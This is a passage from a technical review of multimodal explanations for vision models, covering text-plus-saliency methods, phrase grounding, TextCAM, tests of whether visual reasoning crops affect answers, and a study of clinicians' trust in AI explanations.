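Park and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people judge the model. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer. They guessed whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases.

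| Explanation | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Full model, trained on general descriptions instead of reasons | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and heat map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The combination did best on both datasets, but no group saw the heat map alone. The full model also wrote better sentences (for activities, judges rated 38% of them at least as good as a person's, compared with 21% for the text-only model), so the improvement may have come from the text rather than the map. The test may also have been too easy, because the model writes a reason for its own answer. If the correct answer is "mowing the lawn" and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, participants can tell that the model was wrong without learning anything about how it decided.

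### Matching each phrase to a region

A single heat map for a whole sentence doesn't show which words go with which part of the image. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, link each phrase to its own region. They start from the system that justified bird labels by citing features such as a western grebe's red eyes. That system sometimes mentioned features typical of the species that weren't visible in the photograph. The new method tries to filter out these mistakes:

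1. Generate 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. Split each sentence into phrases, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. Use a separate model to find the region that best matches each phrase and to score the match.
4. Use a network called the phrase-critic to turn the phrases, regions and scores into one score for the sentence.
5. Discard sentences that aren't fluent, and keep the one with the highest score.

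The fourth step is necessary because scores for different body parts aren't comparable. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than one for "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. To train the phrase-critic, the researchers changed some attributes in correct sentences, for example from "red head" to "black head". As with the joint-embedding model for texture phrases, the training penalty was zero when the correct sentence scored at least 1 higher than the altered one.

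Online workers checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 photographs. They found every phrase correct in about 60% of the sentences, compared with about 52% for the original system. When workers compared explanations with and without boxes around the regions, they found the version with boxes more informative 42% of the time and the two equally informative 49% of the time.

The boxes can also show why a phrase is wrong. One sentence described a black-beaked bird as having a "red beak", and the box showed that the bird was holding a red fruit. But the method checks only whether a phrase is true of the photograph, not whether the classifier used the feature it describes.

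### Words for a saliency map

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, get both the words and the regions from the classifier's own channels. Their method adds text to saliency maps such as those from Grad-CAM:

1. For each channel, find the 100 images that activate it most and the 100 that activate it least.
2. Encode these images with CLIP, and find the direction p that best separates the two sets.
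3. For the photograph in question, calculate T = Σ w · a · p over all channels, where a is the channel's average activation and w is its weight in the saliency map for the predicted class.
4. Find a few phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to something close to T.

Suppose one channel's direction corresponds to "speckled" and another's to "brown", and the two directions are at right angles. The speckled channel has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, and the brown channel has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1. Their contributions to T are 6 and 4, so "speckled" ranks first even though the brown channel is more active.

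For the last step, the method gives each candidate phrase a weight ω, which can't be negative, and minimises

½‖T − Σ ω_i e_i‖² + α Σ ω_i + β Σ_{i≠j} ω_i ω_j (e_i · e_j)

where e_i is the CLIP vector for phrase i. The first term measures how badly the phrases fit. The second keeps the list short, and the third discourages near-synonyms. The method can then sort the channels into groups, one per phrase, and draw a separate map for each group. For an American egret, "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" each got a map that highlighted a different region.

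To test the words, Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise shape and another to recognise colour in simple computer-generated scenes. Given the same blue cube, the two produced nearly identical saliency maps, but the method returned "cube" for the first and "blue" for the second. Here the word adds something that the region can't show. The top word was right for all 100 test images with each classifier, but the method chose from only six words (three colours and three shapes).

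Another experiment used a shape classifier trained on images in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 channels raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 84.3% on images without this bias. But the researchers chose those channels with a separate colour classifier, so the result provides little evidence about the accuracy of the method's words.

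The method also has limits that matter for texture. It describes each channel by its most extreme images and chooses from a fixed list of phrases. It also relies on CLIP, which has trouble matching colours to patterns. Every channel is assigned to one of the chosen phrases even if none fits, so the map for "feathered" may include channels that respond to something else. *TextCAM* reports improved human understanding, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people. The most promising use for hard-to-name features may be to use the word and the region to correct each other. A reader who sees "speckled" beside a marked patch of wing can look at the patch to see how fine the speckles are.

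### Image crops within a model's reasoning

Some vision-language models now alternate between writing text and enlarging crops of the image before they answer. *ThinkMorph* (2025) trains a model to generate new images between passages of text, including copies of the original with red boxes around the relevant regions. A model could produce a sensible crop without using it to reach its answer, so these sequences may not explain the answer even though they look like multimodal explanations.

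Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this in two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, using questions about small objects in large photographs. When they replaced the models' crops with crops of the wrong region but kept the text, accuracy fell by only 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points. When they kept the crops but added mistakes to the text, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The first test may understate how much the crops matter, because if a model had already written "the flag is green" after seeing the right crop, swapping the crop later wouldn't remove that information.

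Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* by replacing the crops while the model is still working, so that everything it writes afterwards follows from the wrong crops. The table gives the accuracy of six models on the same kind of question.

| Model | No crops | Model's own crops | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
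| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The first three models hardly depended on what the crops showed. The other three did, though their accuracy fell partly because they often detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting another until they reached the limit. When the researchers made them answer at that point, their accuracy was still well below normal.

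Wang and colleagues also measured how single crops changed the model's margin, meaning the probability it gave to the right answer minus the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one. For DeepEyes, the margin rose by 0.41 after the requested crop and by 0.36 after a crop from somewhere else in the image, so the content of the crop accounted for only 0.05. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose by 0.20 after the requested crop and by 0.00 after the other. Cropping seems to have made DeepEyes more confident almost regardless of what the crop showed. Even for Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the 21% of runs in which the model used crops effectively.

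A model can also depend on intermediate images that don't help it. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,200 visual problems and let them request crops, highlights and added lines, which a separate program drew. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 50.2% with text-only reasoning to 44.6% with the drawings, while the accuracy of o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed. Replacing the requested drawings with wrong ones lowered accuracy by a further 1 to 5 points and changed between a third and a half of the answers. The models nearly always requested something relevant, but the program often drew it incorrectly, which may explain why the drawings didn't help more.

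Better images may not be enough, however. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) describes a model that answered 47.4% of spatial questions correctly in text alone and 41.2% when it also had to generate images. Supplying correct images raised the 41.2% only to 42.0%.

Training can strengthen the link between crop and answer. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for crops that were small but still contained enough information for another model to answer the question. The share of crops with enough information rose from 41% in Pixel-Reasoner, the model they built on, to 76%. After this training, wrong crops reduced accuracy by 3.7 points, more than before but far less than the 17.8 points lost when the text contained mistakes.

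These experiments mostly concern questions about objects and scenes, not texture classification, and newer models may behave differently. But they show that a relevant patch beside a sensible sentence isn't evidence that the model used either one. Replacing the patch and checking whether the answer changes is a much better test.

### Text, images or both

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who trust it too much. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) compared the formats in a controlled study of 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays, each with a finding suggested by an AI system that was right 70% of the time. They saw four sets of 20 X-rays, in which the suggestion came with no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers told participants that a different system made the suggestions for each set, although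 the same classifier made them all.

| Explanation | Average preference (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Both | 2.05 | 43.1 |

People liked text most, but accuracy over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Fluent text seems to have made people more willing to accept a wrong suggestion, and adding the map removed this effect.

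Whether the combination helped depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When a right suggestion came with a good explanation, or a wrong suggestion with a poor one, people who saw both formats were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and more accurate than those who saw either format alone. When quality and correctness didn't match, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, although this could be due to chance. The average benefit over all cases was not significant, and a clinician can't tell in advance whether quality and correctness match, although Kayser and colleagues call the combination the most useful type of explanation.

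The results may not carry over to textures that lack names. The written explanations used medical terms that the participants already knew, and the maps marked places on the same X-ray instead of showing examples from other images. A reference patch could matter more for an unfamiliar texture, as it might in the medical glossaries that pair each term with images. The chick sexing study is closer to this case, although it didn't test words and sketches separately.

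Explanations also take time to read. Clinicians spent about 7 seconds (20%) longer on each X-ray when given both text and a heat map than when given no explanation. Nearly all of the extra time was due to the text, since adding the map to it took only 0.3 seconds more. Unfamiliar wing patches would probably take longer to study than a heat map on an X-ray that the clinician was already examining.
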